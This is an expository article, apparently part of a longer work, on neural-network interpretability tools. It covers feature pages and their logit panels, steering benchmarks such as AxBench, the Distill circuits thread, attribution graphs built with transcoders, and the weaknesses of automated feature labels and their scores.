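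Given these scores, sensible examples and a successful edit aren't enough to prove that a dictionary has found the network's own units, because a direction can have a sensible effect just by overlapping with what the network uses. Learned directions may still be meaningful. The version with limited movement, whose label scores matched the originals, lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room to learn.

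### Deeper models

In a one-layer transformer, the MLP layer writes to the residual stream just before the model calculates its scores. A feature in the middle of a deep model also acts through all the later layers. The usual calculation leaves them out:

logit weights ≈ W_unembed · LN(d_i)

Here LN is the model's final layer normalization. EleutherAI, a research group that uses logit weights to refine its labels, notes that these weights are equivalent to the logit lens, an older method that reads a model's intermediate state as if it were the final one.

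Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a guide to the site's pages, describes an example feature from layer 6 of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 12 layers. The feature's page lists the top positive and negative logits, but the guide mentions no ablation panel. A likely reason is the amount of computation, since ablating a feature in a deep model means rerunning all the later layers for every feature and passage.

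How far the lists of tokens can be trusted depends on the layer. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and took the 20 tokens with the highest logit weights for each feature. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. To get its output score, they greatly strengthened the feature while the model read "In my experience," and calculated

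S_out = (1 − r/V) · p, with the feature strengthened, minus the same quantity without it

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, r is its rank among all possible next tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary.

In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third it was the other way around, and in between both scores were low. So for an early layer, the list of "raised" tokens often only reflects what activates the feature. The top five tokens for one feature in layer 8 are all forms of the word "primary". When Arad and colleagues strengthened it a great deal, the model mostly wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 with forms of "hair" on its list behaved as the list suggests, leading the model to write about a girl with messy hair when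 set to a well-chosen strength.

Running the later layers gives a more reliable list of the tokens a feature affects. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) ran a model on 32 short random prompts with and without strengthening a feature, and averaged the change in each token's logit. This takes several runs of the model per feature, while logit weights need only one matrix multiplication.

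They also describe a feature for which the two sides of the page differ but are both right. It is active on text about business and financial competition, and it makes words about war more likely. Read together, the two sides suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which a reader of the examples alone could miss. Output panels can also help with features that seem dead because they have no examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-based descriptions to find inputs that activate some of these features.

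### Steering controls

Steering is pinned sampling applied to a model that can hold a conversation. Templeton and colleagues used it in 2024 to test features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Holding a feature for code errors at a high value made the model invent an error message for code without bugs. Holding it at a large negative value made the model predict what faulty code would have output without the bug. In one case the model rewrote the code correctly, though this depended on details of the prompt.

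Templeton and colleagues interpreted these features from text that activates them, then intervened on text where they were inactive, so the method did not guarantee that the interpretations would match the effects. But they set the bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, far above what ordinary text produces. The experiment shows that the direction can push the output toward the bridge, and gives weaker evidence about what the feature does at normal strengths.

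Neuronpedia has a similar control that lets readers choose features and strengths and compare the model's ordinary reply with the steered one. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), is the main test of whether features chosen from their pages steer well.

Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's automated labels for each of four layers in the two Gemma 2 models. Each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f), and the benchmark combined the ratings as a harmonic mean:

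score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. This penalizes steering that makes the model mention the bridge but ruins the answer. Wu and colleagues chose the best steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

The table shows the results for the larger model, together with later results from Arad and colleagues.

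| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, with an instruction written by a language model | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, a light form of further training | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained on labeled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means, a direction from texts with the concept to texts without it | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Dictionary feature (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
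| Dictionary feature, unfiltered (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Dictionary feature, output score of at least 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Across all four layers, dictionary features averaged 0.165 and prompting averaged 0.894. Even the difference in means, which takes one subtraction, beat the dictionary feature on 59% of concepts. Features were also poor at detecting whether a text contained the concept. They scored 0.695, where 0.5 is chance, and a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914.

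Wu and colleagues then used labeled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept. The detection score rose to 0.917, but the steering score stayed about the same, at 0.157. A feature picked by its dataset examples may therefore detect a concept well but be a poor way to produce it. They acknowledge that the low scores are partly due to Neuronpedia's automated labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

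Arad and colleagues attributed the poor results to the choice of features. Keeping only features with high output scores raised the results to between two and three times AxBench's published figures, or slightly more at layer 31. But their unfiltered run had already beaten those figures, so the filter accounts for only part of the gain, and only a small part at layer 31. The filtered average also leaves out concepts whose features were filtered out, so it doesn't help a reader looking for one of those concepts.

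In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead labeled features by matching their activity to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept the best matches from each of 11 forums. With features from several forums, steering came close to the LoRA score, but prompting was still better. Adding an output-score filter made only a modest difference, which suggests that good labels can achieve much of what Arad and colleagues used the filter for. Because the method keeps only the best matches, the results don't describe a typical feature page.

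Jørgensen and Hansen also found on-topic answers that the judging model had rated zero for the concept. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model, and see it as more useful for checking a label than for controlling a product. In a browser, steering is mainly for checking labels.

Choosing the right feature to steer remains difficult. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features whose activations correlate best with a behavior gives worse steering than other choices, and connects this to feature splitting. Related features that point in similar directions tend to steer about equally well, so a reader who tries only the top-ranked feature may overlook useful alternatives.

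## Showing how units connect

Dataset examples show what activates a unit, and output panels show how it changes the model's answer. But in a deep network, a unit gets its activation from earlier units and affects the answer mostly through later ones. Microscope drew a graph of each network's layers but not the connections between individual neurons. The Distill circuits articles, by largely the same people, did draw those connections.

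### Making a weight readable

A small grid of weights connects two neurons in neighboring layers of InceptionV1, because each neuron takes input from a patch of the layer before it. A 5 by 5 patch gives a grid of 25 weights. A positive weight means that activity in the first neuron at that position raises the second neuron's activation, and a negative weight means that it lowers it. A neuron in layer 3b can have one such grid for each of the 256 channels in layer 3a, or 6,400 weights in all.

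The grid of weights between two neurons is easy to draw but means little to a reader who doesn't know what the neurons detect. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares a network's weights to a compiled program, which contains every instruction but has lost its variable names. To replace those names, the paper puts an optimised image of each neuron beside the grid. If the first neuron's image shows a wheel, the second's shows a car, and the positive weights are in the bottom rows of the grid, a reader can work out that the second neuron detects wheels at the bottom of its patch.

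A neuron has many inputs, so Voss and colleagues repeat the drawing for several of them in a row, a layout designers call small multiples. For two groups of related neurons, they arrange the drawings in a table of grids, which they use to show how a set of curve detectors connects.

These diagrams inherit the weaknesses of optimised images. If the picture of the first neuron shows only part of what it responds to, the reader will misunderstand the connection as well. The circuits researchers knew this and used the pictures as labels, and did not claim that they covered everything a neuron does.

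A writer can also mislead by drawing only the connections that fit the story. A 2020 Distill article on the first five layers of InceptionV1 lets readers check for this. It shows all 1,056 neurons in those layers as optimised images, sorted into families. Clicking on a neuron shows its weights to the 50 neurons it is most strongly connected to in the layer before and the 50 in the layer after, so readers can compare a hand-picked diagram with a list selected by connection strength.

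The list contains only the largest weights, so it is still not a random sample. For a neuron in 3b, 50 inputs are about a fifth of the channels in 3a. Voss and colleagues described a long tail of small weights that was impractical to look through, and they didn't know how much of the network's behavior was hidden there. They thought polysemantic neurons were a sign that it might be a lot.

Other displays compress a neuron's weights into fewer pictures. One makes an optimised image for each position in the grid, using all the weights at that position. For a car neuron, the result shows windows above wheels. This method fails when one position responds to several very different things. Another display uses non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers with a few non-negative patterns, called factors. Voss and colleagues found that two factors, one for high-frequency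 texture and one for low-frequency texture, explain much of the input that six high-low frequency detectors receive from an earlier layer. Each detector combines the two in a different spatial arrangement. But a factor can be polysemantic too, and studying every neuron through its own factors makes it hard to understand the network as a whole.

### Connections that skip a layer

Many important connections between units pass through an intermediate layer. InceptionV1 has narrow "bottleneck" layers that reduce the computation needed by the larger filters after them, and their neurons are often polysemantic because so much information must fit into a few channels. Voss and colleagues skip these layers by multiplying the weights into the bottleneck by the weights out of it. They call the products expanded weights, and usually calculate them as gradients after replacing every nonlinear step with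 the closest linear one.

Expanded weights can reveal a simpler pattern than direct weights. Neuron 3b:208 detects a black-and-white center, and its strongest inputs are five neurons that separate black and white from color. Its expanded weights to the layer before those five show that together they detect the absence of color in the middle of the patch.

Expanded weights can also hide a strong connection completely. Boundary detectors such as 3b:345 respond where fine texture meets smooth texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. In a simplified version, let a and c be the amounts of fine texture on the left and right. One neuron in the middle layer computes ReLU(a − c), another computes ReLU(c − a), and the boundary detector adds them. The expanded weight from a is then 1 − 1 = 0, so a seems to have no influence. But raising a from 0 to 1 raises the detector's output from 0 to 1 when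 c is 0, and lowers it from 2 to 1 when c is 2.

Voss and colleagues mention calculating the gradient for a particular example as one remedy, but they leave this for a future article. Anthropic's attribution graphs are based on the same idea.

### The Distill format

Distill published the circuits work as a "thread", a collection of short articles on one topic with invited comments from experts in neighboring fields. The editors thought single circuits and small families of neurons were natural subjects for short papers, though unusual ones for machine learning. They asked readers to treat the articles as early, exploratory research. Anyone could join the discussion and propose articles in an open Slack channel. Nine articles appeared in the thread between March 2020 and April 2021.

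The articles combined text, interactive figures and links to Microscope, so a reader could go from a claim about a neuron to that neuron's page. Some also let readers rerun the figures. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) provided the figures in *Curve Circuits* as code for Colab, Google's hosted programming notebooks. To test their reading of the weights, they also set a small network's weights by hand to follow the algorithm they thought they had found. The handmade curve neurons responded to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's do, across a range of angles and radii.

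In July 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year break that might become permanent. They gave burnout among the journal's volunteers as a main reason (Distill, 2021). The editors had spent more than 50 hours on some of the early articles, helping with diagrams and writing, and then had to accept or reject the same articles. When they published articles of their own, critics took it as a sign of corruption.

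They had also stopped believing in the journal's purpose of winning academic credit for interactive articles, because they had concluded that open-minded institutions gave credit anyway and conservative ones didn't. They thought the main obstacle to such articles was the effort each one took and the rare combination of scientific and design skill it required. They recommended that authors publish on their own websites.

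Anthropic's interpretability team publishes the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site that presents itself as a successor to the Distill thread and kept the interactive articles. The team also built PySvelte, which connects Python, the language researchers use for their experiments, to interactive diagrams on web pages. It kept the informal side of the format in regular notes. In *Circuits Updates* (2025), the team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

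Distill's editors had valued the journal's independence from any one author's institution, but the new site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, belongs to Anthropic. Four years later, Willison wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that he was delighted Anthropic had published its two 2025 papers on attribution graphs as web pages with linkable sections and interactive diagrams instead of PDFs.

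### Why the connections disappeared in 2023

The 2023 browser had no counterpart to the 50 neurons before and after. Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the only MLP layer of a one-layer transformer, so there were no earlier or later dictionary features to connect to. Each feature fed forward only to the output, and its logit weights already described that connection.

Bricken and colleagues drew diagrams of features that influence one another through the text the model writes. One feature makes certain tokens more likely, and when the model writes one of them, that token activates another feature. They compared these systems to finite state automata, simple machines that move from one state to another according to fixed rules.

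In the simplest case, a feature makes tokens more likely that activate it again. The base64 feature does this by raising the scores of tokens such as "Qg" and "zA", which are plausible pieces of base64. Two features together can produce variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. Feature A/0/207 is active on the capitalized words and A/0/358 on the underscores, and each makes the other's tokens more likely. A similar pair produces Tamil text, because the tokenizer usually splits a Tamil character into two tokens, one for the block of the character set and one for the character within it.

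Many common Chinese characters have their own token, while others take two. Since the same tokens can follow a complete character and the second half of a split one, the model uses one feature for both and another for first halves. Four features produce simple HTML, and a separate group produces chat logs from IRC, an old messaging system. In the larger dictionary A/4, a chain of features appears to have memorized part of a standard software license.

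The features in these diagrams connect only through the tokens the model writes, so the diagrams don't describe a circuit. Training did not reward the features for working together, and the links between them come from regularities in text. The diagrams are simple partly because most of them use A/0, the smallest dictionary. The HTML system would already be much more complicated in A/1, and even the A/0 version doesn't cover what happens after the model writes a token such as "href", which starts a link.

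### Attribution graphs

To show connections again, this time between dictionary features, researchers needed features in every layer and a way to calculate how one affects another. A sparse autoencoder doesn't provide a way to calculate those effects, because it describes the activations at one point in the network and leaves the nonlinear MLP layers between two points unexplained. Transcoders replace those MLP layers. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Its features each take their input from the residual stream at a single layer, but they help to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

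They then simplified the model for one prompt at a time. They ran the prompt through the real model, recorded where each attention head attended and the size of each normalization step, and held these fixed. They also added back the transcoder's errors, so that the simplified model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Under these conditions, the effect of one feature on another is linear, and each line (or edge) in the graph has a definite value:

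A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of the source feature s, and w(s→t) sums all linear paths from s to the target feature t, including those through attention heads. The edges into t sum to its total input, which determines whether t is active and how strongly. The graph's other nodes are the prompt's tokens, the possible next tokens and the transcoder's errors.

A weight in a Distill diagram is the same for every input. An edge in an attribution graph exists only for one prompt, because it depends on the activation and on where the heads attended. For two features at the same token, part of the edge does come from a fixed number, which Ameisen and colleagues call the virtual weight:

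V(s→t) = (what s writes to the layers before t) · (the pattern t reads)

Suppose the virtual weight V is 0.5. This direct path contributes 2 to t's input when s has an activation of 4, and nothing when s is inactive, although V is still 0.5. The rest of the edge comes from attention and has no fixed value. Readers can therefore use an edge to see what happened on one prompt, and a virtual weight to see what could happen on any prompt.

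In one example, an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying each word's first letter, and from there to features for saying "DAG". Three separate features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers grouped them into a "supernode". They did this by hand because no automatic method they tried could make all the groupings they needed.

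The researchers tested hypotheses from the graphs by changing features in the real model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows that one path computes the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. Reversing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last place but kept the correct tens digit. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91, so the explanation is close but incomplete.

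The rank correlation between an upstream feature's influence in the graph and how much removing that feature affected a downstream one was 0.72. Predictions of a change's effect one layer later were reasonably good, but errors built up quickly over further layers.

### What pruning and error nodes hide

Around a hundred features are active at each token, and a graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. The interface therefore shows a pruned version. The program takes the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, and scales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. If a token provides half of a feature's input and that feature provides 0.4 of the input to the answer, the path has a strength of 0.2. Adding up the paths of every length gives each node an influence score:

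B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here A is the table of scaled edges, and I is the table with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. By default, the program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the answer, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges 500-fold.

Ameisen and colleagues show the trade-off for one acronym prompt. The completeness score in the table measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph explains, counting pruned nodes as unexplained.

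| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The simplified diagrams in the paper's text leave out still more, including necessary but dull features, such as those for "this is a math problem". The researchers did not measure how much these diagrams explain.

Error nodes, another kind of gap, stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a reader can't trace a path back past them. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asks for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so a reader can't find out what triggered the refusal.

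Cross-layer transcoders leave fewer such gaps. In one pair of graphs for the same prompt, 61% of the influence on the answer ran back to the prompt's tokens through features alone, compared with 37% for transcoders trained separately on each layer. Cross-layer transcoders also make the graphs shorter, but this can hide steps that the model takes. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features across the layers, as well as Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. The cross-layer version merged the chain into features in the first layer and did not show the reinforcement.

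The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for well-known people switch them off, so a graph for a question about Michael Jordan doesn't show them. To find them, the researchers compared that question with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

### The open version and its interface

Anthropic released an open version of the method in May 2025. Participants in its Fellows program developed it with Decode Research, the organization behind Neuronpedia (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the library in *circuit-tracer*. The library handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open tools. It needs only a single prompt, while earlier tools required a whole dataset.

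The interface has four panes. One shows the whole pruned graph, with a control for how much to prune. Clicking on a node fills a second pane with the nodes that influence it most and those it influences most, much like the two lists of 50 in the 2020 article. A third pane shows the node's feature page and lets the reader write a label. In the fourth, readers build their own diagram by pinning nodes, grouping them into supernodes and naming the groups.

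The page's web address stores the finished diagram. Anyone who opens the link sees the nodes the author chose and can also inspect everything the author left out, except what the program had already pruned. On Neuronpedia, readers could do all this for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B without writing code, with automated labels already in place.

Hanna and colleagues tested the library on a question that Anthropic had studied in its own models. When Gemma 2 2B is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its graph has a group of features for Texas between Dallas and Austin. The researchers multiplied these features' activations by −4 and set features for California, which they had found with a question about Oakland, to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. As with steering, such large changes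 are only a coarse test of how the model normally reaches its answer.

Combining the graphs for many prompts into one account of a task is an unsolved problem, according to Hanna and colleagues. People also have to do most of the labeling and grouping by hand.

### Adding attention

The first graphs held attention fixed, so they could show what information moved between tokens but not why a head moved it. For some prompts, that leaves out the main thing a reader wants to know. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph correctly shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that token.

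*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added QK attribution and head loadings. QK attribution breaks an attention score into terms for pairs of features, plus terms for biases and errors, which together add up to the score. HeadVis later put this breakdown on each head's own page. Head loadings record how much each head contributed to an edge.

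Head loadings are hard to calculate because a signal can pass through many heads in succession. In a model with 8 heads per layer, a signal crossing ten layers can go through any one head or skip the layer each time, which gives 9¹⁰ routes, or about 3.5 billion. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. With this method, however, connections through MLP layers are no longer linear, and an edge may give little information about prompts that differ even slightly from the one tested.

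In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the input to those heads at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and suggested common aunt names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to get this effect, probably because other heads take over when some stop attending.

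An example about bananas shows why attention heads matter as well as features. Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features that determine the answer get strong input from "banana", and the difference comes from the heads rather than the banana features. One group of heads attends from the color to "banana" when the two match, and another does so when they clash. Replacing yellow with red in the input to these heads was enough to change the answer from yes to no.

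QK attribution doesn't fully explain where a head attends, because tokens compete for its attention. A complete explanation would also cover why the head attended less to the other tokens. The method calculates scores for those tokens too, but a person has to search those scores for the ones that matter.

In April 2026, Neuronpedia added graphs that include attention for Qwen3-1.7B, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS. According to Lin and colleagues, the graphs show transcoder features as circles and Lorsa units, which are learned attention units, as triangles. Clicking a triangle opens a page designed for attention units and shows the features and pairs of features that contributed most to that unit's attention.

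### Connections that hold for every prompt

Virtual weights can in principle show what a feature generally connects to, which a graph for one prompt can't. They are the nearest modern equivalent of the Distill diagrams, but they are hard to interpret in practice because millions of features share the same residual stream. Almost any two features have some virtual weight between them, and it can be large even if the two are never active on the same text. Ameisen and colleagues call such weights interference weights. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights led to features with no clear relation to games.

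They tried weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together:

TWERA(i→j) = V(i→j) · E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution, and E is the average over a large sample of text. If two features are never active together, their TWERA is zero, however large V is. This weighting removed many of the unrelated connections to the game feature and kept sensible ones, such as one to a feature for ultimate frisbee.

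The correction can also inflate very small weights. A virtual weight of 0.01 scores 0.4 if the ratio of averages is 40, and Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small weights got high scores. The formula also misses inhibition. If one feature reliably keeps another switched off, the two are never active together, so their connection scores zero.

A cleaner solution was to look at a narrow task. The researchers took the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and found that most of the virtual weights between them made sense. For example, features for numbers ending in 5 get input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8".

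In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) went back to the weights because they wanted to describe features without depending on a dataset or on a language model that writes labels. They objected that TWERA depends heavily on the text used to calculate it. Their method, WeightLens, assumes that a connection is meaningful only if it is far larger than the others, as measured by its z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average.

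WeightLens processes the layers from first to last. For each transcoder feature, it compares the pattern the feature detects with every token in the vocabulary and keeps the outliers as candidates. It does the same for the tokens the feature promotes, using the feature's logit weights. It then finds earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one and adds the tokens that describe them. Finally, it runs the model on the candidate input tokens and drops those that don't activate the feature. The remaining tokens, reduced to their dictionary forms, become the description.

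The last step matters because some weights can pass the threshold by chance. For connections between features, the threshold is a z-score of 3. If the weights from a layer of 16,384 features followed a normal distribution, about 22 of them would pass. Because of the last step, the description doesn't come from the weights alone, although it needs only single tokens and no large collection of text. The tokens on the output side have no similar check, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues treat that part of the description as optional.

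The paper reports that the descriptions match or beat those of existing methods for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. A list of tokens can't describe features that depend on context, so the paper offers a second method, CircuitLens, which needs text. The builder of a browser with millions of pages could therefore use weights alone to label the simplest features with little compute, but a feature for an argument's tone or a conversation's topic would still need examples.

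### Models with few connections

In 2021, Voss and colleagues hoped that networks with mostly zero weights would eliminate the long tail of small weights, but warned that findings about such networks might not apply to ordinary ones. OpenAI's weight-sparse model of Python code is a test of the idea for language models, and its viewer on Neuronpedia again shows neurons connected by lines. The viewer covers only the MLP layers, so it leaves out attention, as the first attribution graphs did.

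Weightpedia, by Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim, studies individual weights of the same model. According to Lin and colleagues, the two pick nonzero weights at random, set each one to zero and measure how much the model's predictions change on many samples of code. They then look at samples from different ranges of that effect, much as a feature page shows examples from different activation intervals, and at examples for the two units that the weight connects. They want to understand each weight well enough to write a short Python function that predicts when it matters. By April 2026 they had published their first visualizations and a few case studies.

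## Naming units

An address such as 3b:379 identifies a unit exactly, but hundreds of them are hard to remember. The circuits researchers therefore used optimised images as names for neurons, much as programmers give variables recognizable names instead of numbers. *Visualizing Weights* points out that the images are generated automatically, whereas someone reverse engineering a program has to invent variable names.

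A variable name can be incomplete because a programmer who doubts it can read the code. An incomplete unit name in a feature browser is similarly harmless if readers check the rest of the page. They are less likely to check when the name is in words, since "car detector" already sounds like a finding.

### Neuron families

A 2020 Distill article sorted the first 1,056 neurons of InceptionV1 into families, including curve detectors, boundary detectors and Gabor filters, which respond to edges at a particular angle. The article grew out of Chris Olah's project of spending at least a little time on every neuron. Many of the neurons seemed to come in groups, often of a dozen that detected the same thing at different angles or in different colors. Similar groups appeared in other networks.

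The researchers suspected that some families were real, but called many others categories of convenience or had little confidence in them. They had studied some neurons in enough depth to fill an article and looked at others for only a few minutes. Layer 3b also had many neurons that no simple description fit.

They compared their neuron families with the results of Network Dissection, an automatic method that matches each neuron to the closest item on a fixed list of visual concepts and so can't name concepts missing from that list. In layer 3b, it often matched apparent curve or boundary detectors to objects that such an early layer was unlikely to recognize. Its best match for neuron 3b:372 was "cat", but the neuron seemed to detect whiskers pointing left.

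### Labels from a language model

A language model can write a label in its own words. In May 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to do this for every neuron in GPT-2. The Decoder's news article *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* describes three steps. GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activations and writes a short explanation. It then uses the explanation to simulate the neuron's activation on each token. Finally, a program scores the explanation by how closely the simulated activations match the real ones.

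Suppose the label is "food" and the test passage is "She ate some bread quickly". GPT-4 might predict activations of 0, 5, 0, 10 and 0. If the neuron responds only to "bread", its true activations are 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation between the two lists is 0.88, a high score even though the label is too broad.

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons weren't very interesting. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the labels. They also rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its label after seeing how the neuron responded to them. GPT-4's labels were still worse than labels written by people.

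The labels also allowed a new kind of neuron family, based on similar labels. OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2023), explained that it turned each label into a list of numbers representing its meaning, grouped similar labels, and asked GPT-4 to name the groups. This takes far less work than sorting neurons by hand, but a wrong label puts a neuron in the wrong family.

Visitors to the early Neuronpedia wrote more than 10,000 labels in a game that Lin ran there, and half of those labels scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin dropped the game because it served only one part of one research question.

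### Scoring over the whole range

OpenAI had tested its labels on a mixture of a neuron's strongest examples and random text. A dictionary feature is inactive on nearly all random text, so this mainly tests whether a feature's label separates strong activations from zero. Bricken and colleagues therefore changed the test. Given only the feature's label, Claude predicted the activations of 540 tokens, in 60 examples of nine tokens each. Half of the examples came from across the feature's activation intervals. The score was a rank correlation, which measures whether the predictions put the tokens in the right order.

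Dictionary features scored significantly higher than neurons. They also did better on the earlier test of whether a label predicts the tokens that a unit makes more likely. That test addresses a limitation OpenAI had listed, that its labels described only what activates a neuron. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that responds to periods, which might make the next word start with a capital letter or might help count sentences. The label "periods" would fit both.

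Simulating every token is expensive. Bricken and colleagues estimated that simulating 100,000 features on a single passage of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices. Later methods mostly use detection scoring, in which a language model only predicts whether the unit is active on a given passage. According to EleutherAI, labeling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would have cost about $200,000 with earlier methods but costs $1,300 with its own method and the open model Llama 3.1. At less than a tenth of a cent per feature, labeling a whole dictionary is practical.

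### What a good score leaves open

Detection scoring tends to reward broad labels. If a feature responds only to bread, the label "food" will still score nearly perfectly on a test that mixes passages about bread with random text, because the judging model will mark all the bread passages as active and almost none of the others. The error would show up only on passages about other foods, such as cheese or rice. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) credits Ma and colleagues with describing this bias and proposing similar but inactive passages as a remedy.

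McCann adds that a label can be true of a unit and still fail to identify it. The evidence comes from 722 features that researchers had labeled by hand in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. They used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. They gave the label "plural nouns" to 101 features in various layers of both models.

McCann measures the loss in bits. Identifying one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits, and the average label supplies 6.65. With 2.85 bits missing, a reader who knows the label still has to choose among about seven features. The labelers had noticed some of the differences between features with the same label. Their notes on the "plural nouns" features include "algebra contexts" and "multiple languages", but a browser that shows only the label omits them.

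These figures probably don't apply to a typical dictionary. The most common labels mostly concern singular and plural forms, so the collection may contain an unusually large number of similar features. McCann expects labels written by language models to collide even more, because they also tend to be short, but didn't test this. The proposed remedy is to ask a judging model to use a feature's label to tell passages that activate only that feature from passages that activate only a similar one. The label "plural nouns" would score about 50%, the same as guessing, if the similar feature also responded to plural nouns. The test needs roughly 32 times as many questions per feature as detection scoring.

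*DECODE* (2026) describes a related problem that lies in the dictionary rather than the labels. Two features may respond to arbitrary subsets of mathematical terms, with no clear difference between them. Each looks fine on its own page and gets a reasonable label, so scoring features one at a time won't show that the division between them is meaningless.

A good score is also weak evidence of what a unit does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested OpenAI's labels in two ways. It first checked whether a neuron was active on all the text that refers to the labeled concept and on no other text. It then tested, by intervening on the neuron, whether the neuron carries the concept to the model's output. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind their labels implied.

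### The label at the top of the page

A Neuronpedia feature page shows the labels before the tokens whose probability the feature raises and the examples that activate it. A reader who sees the label "Gibbs" first is likely to look for that word in the examples and pay less attention to those without it. In the blinded scoring of 2023, Adam Jermyn avoided this problem by writing an interpretation from the evidence on each page.

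Neuronpedia doesn't hide the label, but it shows where each one came from. A page can have several labels, each with the name of the method and the model that wrote it. The page for feature 105306, from layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B, has three:

| Label | Method | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A list of four unrelated phrases, including "Gibbs Free" and "Sweet Sixteen" | np_acts-logits-general | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
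| Instances of the "%%" symbol, particularly in code or formatting | oai_token-act-pair | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| The token "Gibbs" | oai_token-act-pair | o4-mini |

Neuronpedia shows "No Scores" under each label. The last two labels came from the same method, so the method alone doesn't explain why they differ. The tokens that the feature raises most, such as "2", "u" and "to", don't favor any of the three labels. A reader who saw only one of them would have no reason to doubt it.

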